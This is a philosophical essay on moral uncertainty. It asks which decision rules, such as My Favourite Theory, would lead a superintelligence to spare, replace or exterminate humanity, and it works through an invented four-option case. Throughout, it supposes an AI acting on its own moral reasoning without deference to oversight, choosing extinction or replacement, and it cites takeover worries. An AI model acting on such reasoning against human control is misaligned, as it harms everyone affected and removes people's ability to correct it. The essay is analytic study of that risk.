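# Decision Rules for Moral Uncertainty and What They Would Tell a Superintelligence to Do with Humanity

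## Moral uncertainty and the choice before a superintelligence

Moral uncertainty means being unsure which moral theory is true. A person can be morally uncertain even when they know every ordinary fact that bears on a choice. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) gives the example of Alice, who can spend £20 on a meal at a pleasant restaurant or on four bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. Even if she knows exactly what the money would do either way, she may still not know whether she has to give it away, because she does not know how much she owes to distant strangers.

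Catholic theologians argued in the seventeenth century over what someone in Alice's position should do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Jansenists held that one must avoid any action with even a small probability of being wrong, while Jesuits allowed an action if the principle permitting it was at least as probable as the principle forbidding it. Philosophers returned to the subject late in the twentieth century, particularly in relation to abortion.

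A superintelligence, meaning an AI far more intelligent than humans, could face the same problem with far more than £20 at stake. Suppose it aims to do what is morally right, is unsure what that is, and has the power to decide what happens to humanity. Some moral theories forbid it to kill people for any purpose. Others, taken literally, favour using the matter and energy that people use for something better. Whether the machine spares humanity then depends partly on its decision rule, the procedure it uses to choose an action when it is unsure which moral theory is right. Which rules would keep people alive, and how much would that depend on luck?

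### Credence, choiceworthiness and scale

A credence is a degree of belief, from 0 to 1, that a moral theory is true. In an invented example, Alice has a credence of 0.7 in a theory that permits her to eat out and 0.3 in a theory that requires her to buy the nets. Choiceworthiness is how strongly a theory's reasons, taken together, favour an option. It does not depend on Alice's credence in the theory.

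Ordinal theories only rank options. MacAskill and colleagues think Kant's ethics is plausibly one of them. On Kant's view, murder is worse than lying, and lying is worse than failing to help someone in need, but it makes no sense to ask, even roughly, whether the step from lying to murder is bigger than the step from failing to help to lying. A cardinal theory also fixes how big the steps are, and one way it can do so is by how it ranks risky options. For example, a version of utilitarianism that ranks options by expected wellbeing might treat saving person A for certain as exactly as good as a coin toss that saves either nobody or both B and C. If saving nobody has a value of 0, the coin toss is worth half the value of saving B and C. Saving A is therefore also worth half that value, so the step from saving nobody to saving A is the same size as the step from saving A to saving B and C.

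The numbers remain partly arbitrary, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit assign different numbers to the same temperature. If a cardinal theory scores three options at 1, 2 and 10, doubling each score and adding ten gives 12, 14 and 30 without changing the theory, because the second gap is still eight times the first. An ordinal theory only ranks the options, so 1, 2 and 3 would represent it just as well.

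The size of these gaps can determine which option is best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells an example of Frank Jackson's in which Jill, a doctor, has a patient with a minor skin complaint. Drug A will very likely relieve the complaint without curing it. Of drugs B and C, one will cure the patient completely and the other will kill him, and Jill cannot find out which is which. If a cure scores 100, relief 90 and death −100, then drug A is worth 90, while B and C average 0 each (half of 100 plus half of −100), so Jill should prescribe A. If relief scored −50 instead, the gamble would beat the safe drug, but the ranking would still put cure first and death last, so an agent who knew only the ranking could not distinguish the two cases.

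Jill is unsure about pharmacology, and philosophers dispute whether an agent should handle doubts about ethics in the same way. An agent hedges when it lets theories it thinks less likely to be true influence its choice, and some philosophers hold that a moral agent should not hedge at all. Hedging also faces a technical difficulty, because two cardinal theories may have no common unit. For example, a rights-based theory forbids killing one person to save fifty, while utilitarianism requires it, and MacAskill and colleagues see no intuitive answer to which theory has more at stake.

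Writers on AI sometimes use "moral uncertainty" to mean uncertainty about an agent's utility function rather than about which moral theory is true. The Alignment Forum's entry *Moral uncertainty* gives the example of an agent for which eating cake is worth 8 if Lee Harvey Oswald shot Kennedy and 10 if he did not. This agent has a reason to study political history, and the entry requires that some conceivable observation could settle its doubt. Doubt about which moral theory is true is harder to resolve, because fundamental moral truths, if there are any, hold necessarily, and historical records can't show which theory is right.

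### A machine that wants to do right and is not sure what that is

Both the machine's good will and its doubt are controversial assumptions.

The case against assuming that a superintelligence would be benevolent begins with the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom stated in 2012. It holds that more or less any level of intelligence could be combined with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. In his example, a superintelligence turns all matter, including humans, into paperclips. Müller and Cannon identify the thesis as one of two premises in the standard argument that AI threatens human existence. The other is that AI may become superintelligent and escape human control. They object that humans can ask whether their own goals are sensible, so a superintelligence should be able to do the same, and should notice that making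 paperclips is not worthwhile.

Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, replies that this misreads the thesis, which separates intelligence from goals and is compatible with a tight connection between intelligence and moral reasoning. A superintelligence might write better ethics papers than anyone alive and have no interest in acting on them. The ability to revise its goals doesn't change much, because a revision usually looks like a loss when judged by its current goal. In a summary for general readers, Dung gives the example of a footballer who wants his team to win. If he stopped wanting that, he might join the other side, so the desire itself gives him a reason to keep it.

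Dung also responds to a more ambitious argument, which he finds in Häggström. Its premises are that there are objective moral truths (moral realism), that they are knowable, and that nobody can sincerely judge that they ought to do something without having some motivation to do it (moral internalism). The conclusion is that a superintelligence would discover these truths and want to act on them. The premises are respectable. In the 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65 per cent of metaethicists accepted or leaned towards realism and 41 per cent internalism, although 45 per cent favoured internalism's denial. Dung replies that internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. If a machine announced that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, an internalist would conclude that it had never made a genuine moral judgement, but the machine would still have killed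 everyone.

The opposite case is harder to make, and Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, offers it as devil's advocate. He points out that even "maximise paperclips" is badly underspecified, since it doesn't settle whether to count staples, clips 20 nanometres long, or clips too flimsy to hold paper. No programmer could supply all the answers in advance, so a machine with a complex final goal has to learn what that goal is. Learning needs a standard of correctness, and if that standard were a further goal, it would be the real final goal. Petersen instead proposes coherence among all the machine's beliefs and goals as the standard. Because software can copy and split itself, a machine reasoning this way would find no sharp line between itself and its successors, or between itself and the designers who gave it a purpose. The same reasoning then extends to everyone else's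 goals. He argues that fitting all those goals together plausibly just is ethical reasoning. The argument is a long chain of plausible steps, and Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30 per cent. He exempts machines whose goals are simple enough to specify beforehand.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls paperclip scenarios highly unrealistic because they assume that intelligence and values are completely separate. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that if moral realism is true and a future AI is a genuine moral agent, it will adopt the objective values whether or not its designers want it to.

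If moral truths resemble mathematical ones, a superintelligence might work them out and have nothing left to be uncertain about. MacAskill and colleagues give three grounds for moral uncertainty in people: ethics is difficult, intelligent and reflective people disagree about it, and people are generally overconfident (subjects who claim to be 98 per cent certain are wrong about 30 per cent of the time). The overconfidence figures come from human subjects and may not apply to a machine. Disagreement could give a superintelligence reason for uncertainty if other AI systems of similar ability reached different conclusions. Nobody knows how difficult ethics would be for a superintelligence.

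This section grants both assumptions anyway. The orthogonality thesis is compatible with them. If nearly any final goal can go with great intelligence, so can the goal of acting rightly, and Dung leaves open how hard it would be to build such a machine on purpose. At least one developer, Anthropic, has this aim for its present systems. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character it wants its AI model Claude to have, Anthropic aspires to "a genuinely good, wise, and virtuous agent". The document also puts broad safety ahead of Claude's own ethics. Anthropic says this is mainly because its efforts to give Claude good enough values may fail. The superintelligence in the question has no such priority above its ethics and acts on its own moral reasoning, including its doubts.

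A superintelligence with good motives could still be harmful. Dung concedes in a footnote that a morally adequate superintelligence might cause humanity's extinction if extinction were morally good, and adds that people then probably ought not to resist. But a superintelligence that is uncertain about morality could end humanity by acting on a false theory, in which case the extinction might not be good.

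### Why doubt might protect people

A choice of dinner shows why someone might still find the machine's uncertainty reassuring. Jane can order foie gras or a vegetarian risotto and would enjoy them equally. She thinks animal welfare most likely has no moral value, but she takes seriously the view that it does. She loses nothing by ordering the risotto, and it is the better choice if her favoured view is wrong, so MacAskill and colleagues conclude that ordering the foie gras would be inappropriate. A superintelligence might reason similarly about humanity. Humans may not be worth keeping, but killing them all could be a grave wrong, and they take up very little of the universe.

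Eric Schwitzgebel's blog post *Humble Superintelligence* (9 January 2026) develops a broader hope of this kind in response to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Schwitzgebel agrees that superintelligent AI would bring a significant chance of human extinction, but he thinks designers could reduce the danger by making the AI humble, cautious and multilateral.

A humble agent sees a significant chance that someone who disagrees with it is right. Schwitzgebel's model is a professor teaching Kant who could out-argue any student but can still accept that a student is right about some point of interpretation. Imagining an equally expert philosopher who disagrees helps the professor, and a superintelligence could likewise imagine another superintelligence with a contrary view. A cautious agent often refrains from doing what it thinks best when that would be disruptive.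 It takes a small step, waits to see how others react, and reassesses. A multilateral agent seeks the support of others, including humans and differently designed AIs, before it acts, and does not manipulate them to get it.

The proposal stems from Schwitzgebel's complaint that standard consequentialist and decision-theoretic ethics implicitly make everyone "a decider for the world". If an outcome needs only one person's action, a lone dissenter can bring it about even when the other 99 per cent of people think it is worse than the alternative.

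Schwitzgebel finds precedents in Edmund Burke's conservatism and in ancient Daoism, and imagines a Daoist superintelligence that regards humans much as a nature lover regards wild animals. Jared Harris, commenting on the post, doubted that this attitude is stable. He thought it could slide into preserving natural beauty against the wishes of the less powerful, or into managing them invisibly. Schwitzgebel was inclined to agree. Some nature lovers do cull wild animals, which supports Harris's doubt.

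The larger difficulty is that humility alone only describes how the machine distributes its credence. A machine with a credence of 0.3 that its human critics are right can still go ahead because its credence that they are wrong is 0.7. Schwitzgebel writes that caution is often a corollary of humility, but this holds under only some decision rules. When he has the machine hold back from what it thinks best, or wait for approval, he supplies part of a decision rule, and that part provides much of the protection. Some of his support for caution comes from uncertainty about facts rather than morals. He argues that when several superintelligences respond to one another, none of them can foresee the consequences of intervening. That would make even a machine that was sure of its ethics hesitate.

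Jane's dinner is a poor guide for a related reason. None of the views she takes seriously favours the foie gras. But on a theory that every available resource should go to better minds than ours, even a small reserve for humanity is a loss. A machine with some credence in that theory needs a rule for weighing that loss against humanity's claim.

### Robust and contingent verdicts

A crude example shows how much the rule matters. Suppose the machine has a credence of 0.55 in a theory that favours replacing humanity with better minds and 0.45 in a theory that forbids killing people (invented figures again). If it follows whichever theory it thinks more probable, humanity dies, though a new argument that shifted 0.06 of its credence to the other theory would reverse the decision. If it instead multiplies each credence by the stakes under that theory, it replaces humanity when the stakes are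 equal (0.55 against 0.45) and spares it when the stakes are twice as high under the theory that forbids killing (0.55 against 0.90). This second reversal can happen without anyone changing their mind about ethics, if someone chooses a different way of putting the two theories on one scale.

For questions of human survival, a verdict is robust if it holds under reasonable changes in the credences, the scales used for the theories' assessments, the set of options, and the default, which is what happens if the machine does nothing or there is no agreement among the theories. A verdict is contingent if a reasonable change in any one of these overturns it. Moving a credence from 0.55 to 0.49 is reasonable, since a careful agent with the same evidence could have started at either figure. It is also reasonable to swap one scale for another when nothing in the theories favours the first. It is not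 reasonable to exclude a whole family of moral theories because its verdicts are inconvenient.

Jane's choice of the risotto is robust by this test. It holds as long as she has any credence above zero that animals matter, regardless of how much she thinks is at stake or what else is on the menu. It would become contingent if she came to take seriously a view on which she ought to order the foie gras.

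A robust verdict does not guarantee a good outcome. A machine could follow a rule that leads to human extinction under every reasonable set of credences and every reasonable scale, and that verdict would be as robust as Jane's.

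## What the moral theories themselves say about replacing humanity

Every decision rule takes the verdicts of moral theories as input, so a machine has to work out those verdicts before it can apply a rule. Four kinds of theory have different implications for humanity. Total utilitarianism, or the total view, ranks outcomes by the sum of wellbeing, whoever has it. A rights view forbids killing people even for a greater good. A human-centred view gives special weight to humanity's own continuation and projects. A suffering-focused view gives priority to preventing suffering, in some versions even if that means extinction.

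### The total view

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom supposes that the right action is always the one that produces the greatest balance of pleasure over suffering, and imagines a machine that acts on this. In a passage quoted in Häggström's *Superintelligence odds and ends II* (2014), Bostrom says the machine might turn the accessible universe into hedonium, which is matter that runs computations to produce pleasure. Everyone alive would probably die, because simulating existing human brains isn't the most efficient way to produce pleasure.

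Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, list nine ways in which a digital mind could be a "super-beneficiary", meaning that it could get more wellbeing out of resources than any human can. Software can copy itself quickly and with few resources. Fast hardware could fit thousands of subjective years into one calendar year. Humans evolved to feel a lot of pain and limited pleasure because this helped their ancestors reproduce, but a designer could give digital minds a different balance. Digital minds may also need less energy to stay alive. If the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life.

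The total view also assumes that creating happy beings is good. Some philosophers reject this, following Jan Narveson's slogan that "morality is about making people happy, not making happy people". Shulman and Bostrom point out that a strict version of Narveson's position gives people no moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations, and they think most people would reject it for that reason. On the total view, a new happy life counts for as much as an equal gain to someone who already exists. Shulman and Bostrom say that once super-beneficiaries exist, a simple utilitarian should give them everything and let humanity perish when it is no longer useful.

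Bostrom does not want this to happen. He suggests keeping a small preserve, such as the Milky Way, where humans and animals could flourish for billions of years while about a hundred billion other galaxies became hedonium. Shulman and Bostrom later consider a similar division by comparing three policies: giving all resources to humans, giving them all to super-beneficiaries, and giving 99.99 per cent to super-beneficiaries and 0.01 per cent to humans. For a total utilitarian, the third policy is about 99.99 per cent as good as the second. They think it may also be more than 90 per cent as good as the first from an ordinary human perspective, because digital minds would make the world so rich that even 0.01 per cent would be an astronomical fortune.

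Häggström objects that the fraction is irrelevant. He imagines Bostrom finishing the superintelligence's program and choosing between hedonium everywhere and hedonium everywhere except the Milky Way. The two worlds differ only in the Milky Way, where the preserve might hold 10<sup>24</sup> thriving beings and hedonium would hold 10<sup>45</sup> even happier ones. According to the theory, choosing the preserve would be a far greater wrong than anything anyone has done on Earth. Häggström suggests that excusing it as a small fraction of the total is like excusing a murder because more than seven billion other people are still alive. He admits that he still shares Bostrom's preference for the preserve.

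Häggström is right that the total view counts against the preserve, because the theory adds up wellbeing and the sum is lower with the preserve than without it. Bostrom's defence is that someone who prefers the preserve does not give acting morally absolute priority. A superintelligence that always tries to do what is right can't use this defence, so it needs a moral reason to keep the preserve. Shulman and Bostrom offer one when they describe their compromise as partly a hedge against moral error, but they recognise that this reason may not be enough. Depending on how an agent handles its uncertainty about the value of creating new lives, it might set something aside for existing humans while thinking this is probably a mistake, or it might give everything to super-beneficiaries while thinking this is unlikely to be best. Shulman and Bostrom find the first result more plausible.

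One can favour replacing humanity without being a utilitarian. Shiller (2017), in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, assumes that people will be able to create artificial minds with every morally relevant feature of human ones, and that it will be comparatively easy to leave out vices such as cruelty. He starts from a principle that most people accept, that it is wrong to do great harm to future generations for a comparatively small benefit to the present one, even if the choice also changes who will be born. Such a choice makes no particular future person worse off, because different people will exist, so the principle must concern how well off future people are overall. Shiller sees no good reason why the principle should forbid lowering that level but not favour raising it. Since artificial minds could live much better lives on the same resources, he concludes that humanity should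 arrange its own extinction to make room for them.

This does not support a machine killing people. Shiller's principle applies only when the present generation would lose comparatively little, and he explicitly rejects forcing the change on anyone. He imagines people gradually having fewer children, with artificial descendants for company. He calls this the good and decent thing to do but leaves open whether it is an obligation. He also allows for keeping a token number of humans for diversity. Total utilitarians have less reason to wait for humanity to die out, because in the meantime people use resources that could support happier minds.

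The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks thinks such ideas are already dangerous. In AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), he argues that utilitarians are much more common among people who build AI than in the general population, and that they might risk human extinction to fill the cosmos with blissful AIs. He cites a single estimate, by the Berkeley researcher Andrew Critch, that about 10 per cent of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they believe AI will be morally superior to humans. Hendrycks concedes that perhaps none of the influential people he names would endorse extinction.

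He objects that the 0.01 per cent reserve would leave humans living in a terrarium, and that it would protect them only as long as nobody had to choose between it and a larger gain in wellbeing. Suppose the public voted to keep humans in control of every part of society. A utilitarian who thought this would sacrifice too much future wellbeing might release AIs capable of taking over, even without any guarantee that humans would survive.

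The best replies to the essay are in the comments on *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that recommended it. One commenter says that utilitarians can favour human survival because they may doubt that AIs will have any wellbeing, or fear that AIs' lives will be bad. This is a good reason for caution now, but it would not restrain a superintelligence that knew how to create reliably happy minds.

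Another, more damaging complaint in the comments is that Hendrycks largely assumes impartial utilitarianism is wrong because it can lead to a conclusion that he and many others dislike. Impartial utilitarianism would also have required slave owners to free their slaves, which they would have disliked too. His preferred alternative, Eigenism, also leads to unwelcome conclusions. It weights each person's care for others by how closely connected they are. According to one commenter, the paper that sets it out gives the family dog about 75 per cent of the moral weight of all strangers from different cultures combined.

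The comparison with slavery shows that a conclusion can be unwelcome and still correct, but not that replacing humanity is right. Hendrycks also objects that a small group should not gamble with everyone's future, an objection that would hold even if utilitarianism were true.

### The rights view

On a rights view, each person has a claim not to be killed, and a benefit to someone else doesn't cancel it. The enormous gain to the minds in a hedonium universe therefore wouldn't cancel the claims of the people killed to make room for them.

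Deontological theories judge acts mainly by duties and prohibitions, and how firmly they protect people depends on the version. D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, distinguishes strict from moderate forms. Strict deontologists think some acts are wrong whatever the consequences. Moderate deontologists think the reasons against harming people are much stronger than the reasons for benefiting them, but not infinitely stronger, so they might allow someone to kill one person to save a million.

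That exception looks alarming when a whole universe is at stake. But many deontologists accept a procreation asymmetry, on which we have strong reasons not to create people with bad lives and weak or no reasons to create people with good ones. If creating happy minds counts for little or nothing, even a vast number of them can't outweigh the killing. A moderate deontologist who dropped the asymmetry would have to say how many new happy lives justify a death, and a superintelligence could probably create more than that.

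Yet D'Alessandro argues that the same asymmetries could make a deontological AI dangerous. Having a child is both a harm and a benefit, because the child will feel both pain and pleasure. If harms count for much more than benefits, having a child is wrong unless the good in the child's life will be far greater than the bad. The argument assumes only that the good in an ordinary life doesn't outweigh the bad many times over, which can be true even if most lives aren't miserable.

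A machine that accepted the argument would not necessarily hurt anyone. Deontologists usually understand duties as agent-relative, meaning that each agent must avoid doing wrong itself, whatever others do. Such a machine might only refuse to help people have children. But if it expected humans to use it, or a later version of it, to colonise galaxies or mass-produce digital minds, it would be partly responsible for creating perhaps 10<sup>23</sup> or 10<sup>38</sup> beings who would all suffer to some extent. If its duty is to commit as few wrongs as possible over its whole existence, killing about 10<sup>10</sup> people now could look like the lesser wrong.

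Several philosophers defend that understanding of duty. Others think an agent must not do wrong now, even to keep itself from doing more wrong later. A machine that followed this rule wouldn't kill everyone, but D'Alessandro thinks it might still persuade a small group of leaders to end human reproduction. It might even sterilise everyone, if it judged this permissible.

Other deontological theories have different weaknesses. John Taurek denied that many deaths are worse than one. Some philosophers who follow him would decide whether to save a larger or a smaller group by tossing a coin weighted by the size of each group. If the alternatives were human extinction and the death of half the population, this method would give extinction a one-in-three chance.

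D'Alessandro argues that adding a rule never to kill people would not solve the problem, because almost every act has some chance of killing someone, and a ban on all such risks would leave the machine unable to do anything. A ban on risks above some threshold gives no guidance when every option exceeds it. For example, a machine forced to cause either a thousand deaths or human extinction needs a rule that ranks extinction as worse.

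D'Alessandro shows that a moral theory can contain many prohibitions on harm and still endanger people. His extinction scenario depends on a chain of contested claims. He remarks that an ordinary person whose favourite theory condoned something so dangerous would take this as strong evidence against the theory, but he doubts that an AI would. This concern is most serious for an AI that follows a single theory, because one that takes several seriously can weigh the others against an argument for extinction.

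### The human-centred view

Bernard Williams imagined a case in which impartial morality seems to favor getting rid of humanity. In *The Human Prejudice*, as D'Alessandro recounts it, benevolent and fair-minded aliens study human history and conclude that things will never improve in this part of the universe until humans are gone. If morality consisted entirely of universal principles, and the aliens understood them better than people do, it would be hard to find a moral reason to resist. Williams still thought it would be right to resist. He thought one question would then remain, which Speaking of Research's 2011 blog post *Gorgons Visit Earth* quotes as "Which side are you on?" D'Alessandro takes him to suggest that loyalty to humanity is itself an ethical reason.

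Critics reply that loyalty to a species is no better than loyalty to a race. Shulman and Bostrom urge anyone defending special privileges for humans to remember that people once used similar positions to justify oppressing other humans and abusing animals. *Bernard Williams on the Human Prejudice* (Diamond, 2018) describes Williams as rejecting the analogy with racism and sexism, and *A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau, 2016) defends Williams against Julian Savulescu and Peter Singer. Savulescu argues, among other things, that species membership is arbitrary, a complaint the aliens could also make about their victims.

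Williams's argument from loyalty gives people a reason to take humanity's side because they are human. A superintelligence could accept this argument and conclude that its own loyalties lie with other digital minds. It would have its own reason to protect people only if humanity had a special value that any agent should respect, or if it counted itself as a member of the human community.

A machine might have a reason to favour humanity because of values that any agent could respect, or because it shares a social life with humans. D'Alessandro mentions philosophers who find value in humanity's long-term plans, in the story that its survival would make, or in diversity for its own sake. D'Alessandro offers these as non-moral reasons, so a machine that acts only on moral reasons would need a further argument that they count morally. Shulman and Bostrom consider the principle that people owe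 more to those who share their social lives than to remote strangers. They note that it would cover digital minds who worked as administrators or personal assistants. A machine in such a role could apply the same principle to the people it worked with, which would give it a reason to favour humanity, though perhaps also the other machines it worked with.

### The suffering-focused view

According to D'Alessandro's summary of *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), David Benatar concludes that it would be better if humans and other species became extinct, and better still, other things being equal, if this happened soon. He argues that most human lives are very bad, so bringing someone into existence does them an impermissible harm, whereas not having a child wrongs nobody, even if the child's life would have been good. He later argued that people cause so much pain and death that creating another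 person is wrong even if that person would also do a lot of good.

Benatar's arguments are against starting lives, so someone can accept them and still think it wrong to kill people who want to go on living. His reasoning therefore supports a future without people more clearly than it supports a machine that ends humanity by force.

Negative utilitarianism can recommend force. In its strictest form, it ranks outcomes only by how much suffering they contain, so happiness cannot offset suffering. A painless end to all sentient life would prevent all further suffering, so no outcome could be better. A universe of minds that never suffered would be equally good, but any failure that caused suffering would make it worse.

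Even ordinary utilitarianism could lead to the same result. Häggström considers the case where every sentient being feels more suffering than pleasure over its life. The highest possible balance of pleasure over suffering would then be zero, in a world with no sentient beings, so a utilitarian superintelligence would try to exterminate them all. Häggström and many others report being mostly happy, but he thinks evolution might have given people badly mistaken views about their own happiness.

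Other suffering-focused views reject extinction. On a theory that gives suffering ten times the weight of happiness, for instance, a very happy future with a little suffering is still better than an empty one. Shulman and Bostrom describe another view, on which there is no general duty to fill the future with happy beings, only a duty to keep its total wellbeing above zero. If some suffering is bound to occur, it may be best on this view to create many happy minds to offset it. A theory can also prioritise preventing suffering but prohibit killing, in which case the machine should prevent as much suffering as it can by other means.

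There may also be practical reasons against extinction. If suffering exists on distant planets, or if sentient life could evolve again on an empty Earth, a surviving civilisation could intervene.

### The shared case

An invented example puts the four theories side by side. Call it the shared case, since it allows anyone to compare how different decision rules handle the same choice. A superintelligence has four options:

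- REPLACE: kill humanity and turn all reachable resources into the best possible minds.
- RESERVE: leave humanity a safe, small share of resources and use the rest for other minds.
- LEAVE: leave humanity in control of all reachable resources.
- END: painlessly end all sentient life and create none.

The machine knows that each option will work as described, so its only doubts are moral. It divides all its credence among the four theories. On each theory, the best option scores 100 and the worst scores 0. All the figures are made up for illustration.

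| Theory | Credence | REPLACE | RESERVE | LEAVE | END |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Total view | 44% | 100 | 99 | 20 | 0 |
| Rights view | 26% | 0 | 90 | 100 | 10 |
| Human-centred view | 20% | 10 | 60 | 100 | 0 |
| Suffering-focused view | 10% | 60 | 30 | 0 | 100 |

The total view is the machine's favourite theory, but the other three together are more probable (56 per cent against 44).

On the total view, REPLACE comes first because it produces the most wellbeing. Shulman and Bostrom's division would give RESERVE about 99.99, and the lower figure of 99 leaves room for a larger reserve or for the resources needed to keep it safe. LEAVE gets 20 on the assumption that people would use some of their resources to create happy digital minds. If they filled the universe with ordinary human lives instead, and Häggström's ratio of 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>45</sup> held everywhere, LEAVE would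 score close to 0. END comes last because it produces no wellbeing, assuming that lives are good on balance. If Häggström's gloomy scenario were true, END would come first.

The rights view ranks LEAVE first because it kills nobody and takes nothing from anyone. RESERVE kills nobody either, but it takes control of resources that people might otherwise have had. Shulman and Bostrom note that deontological theories often forbid redistributing other people's possessions, so RESERVE's score of 90 makes sense only if most of the reachable universe doesn't yet belong to anyone. REPLACE and END both kill everyone, but REPLACE comes last because it also uses what people owned, and perhaps their bodies, for the benefit of others. Placing REPLACE below END is the least secure ranking in the table, because END also kills every animal, and a theorist who thought that animals have rights could reasonably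 reverse the order.

LEAVE also comes first on the human-centred view, since it keeps both humanity and its projects going on the largest scale. RESERVE gets 60, well below the more than 90 per cent that Shulman and Bostrom suggest for an ordinary human perspective. They are thinking mainly of how rich people would be, but someone who cares about humanity's projects may also mind that people have lost control of nearly everything, which is the point of Hendrycks's terrarium. REPLACE gets 10 because the new minds might remember humanity or continue some of its work, whereas END would leave nobody to do either.

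The fourth row represents a suffering-focused view that accepts extinction, because this version is a harder test for the decision rules. END ranks first. REPLACE gets 60 because the best possible minds would suffer very little, but there would be a great many of them. RESERVE gets 30 because it creates nearly as many of these minds and also lets human suffering continue. LEAVE ranks last because people could spread suffering across the reachable universe, both their own and that of the animals and digital minds they created. Shulman and Bostrom want any compromise to include measures against creating extremely bad lives, even if humans are somewhat worse off as a result, and a RESERVE with strong measures of this kind might deserve more than 30.

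No option in the table is like Jane's risotto, which was at least as good as the foie gras on every view she took seriously. RESERVE comes closest to a compromise, but every theory ranks at least one other option above it.

The scores can't yet be compared between theories because they have no common unit. REPLACE beats LEAVE by 80 points on the total view, and LEAVE beats REPLACE by 100 on the rights view, but this doesn't mean that the rights view has more at stake. Multiplying every score in the total view's row by a million would still represent the same view, but that row would then outweigh the others under any rule that adds up the columns. If the rights view only ranks options, its scores of 90 and 10 mean only that those options come second and third.

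## Following the most probable theory or the option most likely to be permissible

The simplest response to moral uncertainty is to pick the most plausible theory and do what it requires. Philosophers call this rule My Favourite Theory. In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson (2022) says that many people already live this way, calling themselves Kantians, libertarians or utilitarians and trying to follow the theory they like best. Under the rule, an option is appropriate if and only if it is permissible on some theory in which the agent has at least as much credence as in any other. "Appropriate" here means what a rational and conscientious agent with the same moral doubts would choose.

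In the shared case, the machine considers the total view most probable, at 44 per cent. Only REPLACE is permissible on that view, so the machine kills everyone. It would do the same if eight percentage points moved from the total view to the rights view, because the total view would still be more probable, at 36 per cent to 34.

Edward Gracely defended the rule in 1996, in one of the earliest modern papers on moral uncertainty. He thought that ethical systems describe morality too differently for anyone to compare how good an act is under one with how wrong it is under another. He called the attempt "ultimately meaningless and fruitless", in a passage that MacAskill and colleagues quote. On his view, an agent therefore can't weigh a slight benefit under the likeliest theory against a serious wrong under a less likely one, and should instead work out which system is most likely to be right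 and follow it.

Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defended My Favourite Theory in 2014. The rule needs no common unit between theories, and it works as well for ordinal theories as for cardinal ones, because it depends only on which options the favourite theory permits. It also has the agent act on a moral view that the agent holds. A machine that chose RESERVE in the shared case would not be doing so, because no theory ranks RESERVE first, so the machine would be certain that it was not doing what was best.

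Gustafsson and Torpman also repaired two faults in the simple rule, one of which arises when theories tie for most probable. *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* (MacAskill and Ord 2018) describes John, who divides his credence equally between a pro-choice view and a radical pro-life view. If he may follow either view, he can sabotage an abortion clinic on Wednesday under the pro-life view and punish himself for it on Thursday under the pro-choice view. The repaired rule requires him to keep to the view he has been following.

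The other fault concerns choices like Jane's dinner, where the simple rule lets her order the foie gras because her favourite view permits both dishes. Gustafsson and Torpman's version turns to the next most credible theory when the favourite permits every option. This could save humanity if the machine had to choose between REPLACE and RESERVE and the total view rated them exactly equal, because the machine would then follow the rights view. But the total view rates RESERVE at 99, below REPLACE, and the machine would still have to choose REPLACE if that rating were 99.99.

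### How to count theories

Suppose the machine now notices that what it called the total view is really three theories, which disagree about how much the wellbeing of insects counts but agree on every ranking in the shared case. It gives them credences of 15, 15 and 14 per cent. Its credence that some version of the total view is true is still 44 per cent, and it has not changed its mind about killing people. But the rights view, at 26 per cent, is now its favourite theory, so it lets humanity live. The rights view permits both LEAVE and RESERVE, and on Gustafsson and Torpman's version of the rule, the human-centred view, at 20 per cent, breaks the tie in favour of LEAVE.

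Further distinctions can reverse the result again. Suppose the machine splits deontology into strict and moderate versions, at 13 per cent each, and the human-centred view into two versions, at 10 per cent each. Two versions of the total view, at 15 per cent each, are then tied as the most probable theories, and both require REPLACE.

My Favourite Theory's recommendation can depend on how finely moral theories are divided, which MacAskill and Ord call the problem of theory individuation. In their example, Sophie can kill one person to save ten. She has 60 per cent credence in utilitarianism, which requires the killing, and 40 per cent in a theory that forbids it. She then learns that there are two slightly different versions of utilitarianism and gives each 30 per cent credence. My Favourite Theory switches from requiring the killing to forbidding it, because the theory that forbids it is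 now the one she finds most probable.

Gustafsson and Torpman answer with a criterion for counting theories. Two theories are versions of the same theory if and only if the agent is certain that it will never face a situation in which they prescribe different things. A person might be certain of this about two theories that differ only in bizarre cases. A superintelligence that expects to manage much of the reachable universe will rarely be certain of it. It will probably face some decision that depends on the wellbeing of insects, so it must count three total views, and it must divide its other theories for the same reason.

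The criterion gives a definite answer, but MacAskill and Ord argue that the answer can be absurd. In their example, Tracy must choose between a larger total benefit, shared unequally, and a slightly smaller one, shared equally. She has 2 per cent credence in utilitarianism, which favours the larger total, and 98 per cent in prioritarianism, on which benefits to worse-off people count for more. She doesn't know how much more, so she divides the 98 per cent equally among 98 versions of prioritarianism, all of which favour the equal distribution. But these versions would disagree in some rare cases, so they count as separate theories under the criterion. Utilitarianism is then the most probable theory, and Tracy has to follow it even though she thinks it is 98 per cent likely to be false. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, get a similar result by splitting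 90 per cent credence in utilitarianism ten ways, which leaves egoism as the most probable theory at 10 per cent.

The machine could end up in Tracy's position with far worse results. Suppose it divides the total view into five equally credible versions, and the rights view and the human-centred view into three each. Each of these versions then has a probability below 9 per cent. If the suffering-focused view remains undivided, it becomes the most probable theory at 10 per cent, and the machine chooses END. A strict negative utilitarianism might well remain undivided for longer than its rivals, because it doesn't have to specify how much happiness makes up for how much suffering. The machine would then end all sentient life because of a theory it thinks is 90 per cent likely to be false, even though every other theory ranks END last or next to last.

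### Counting options instead

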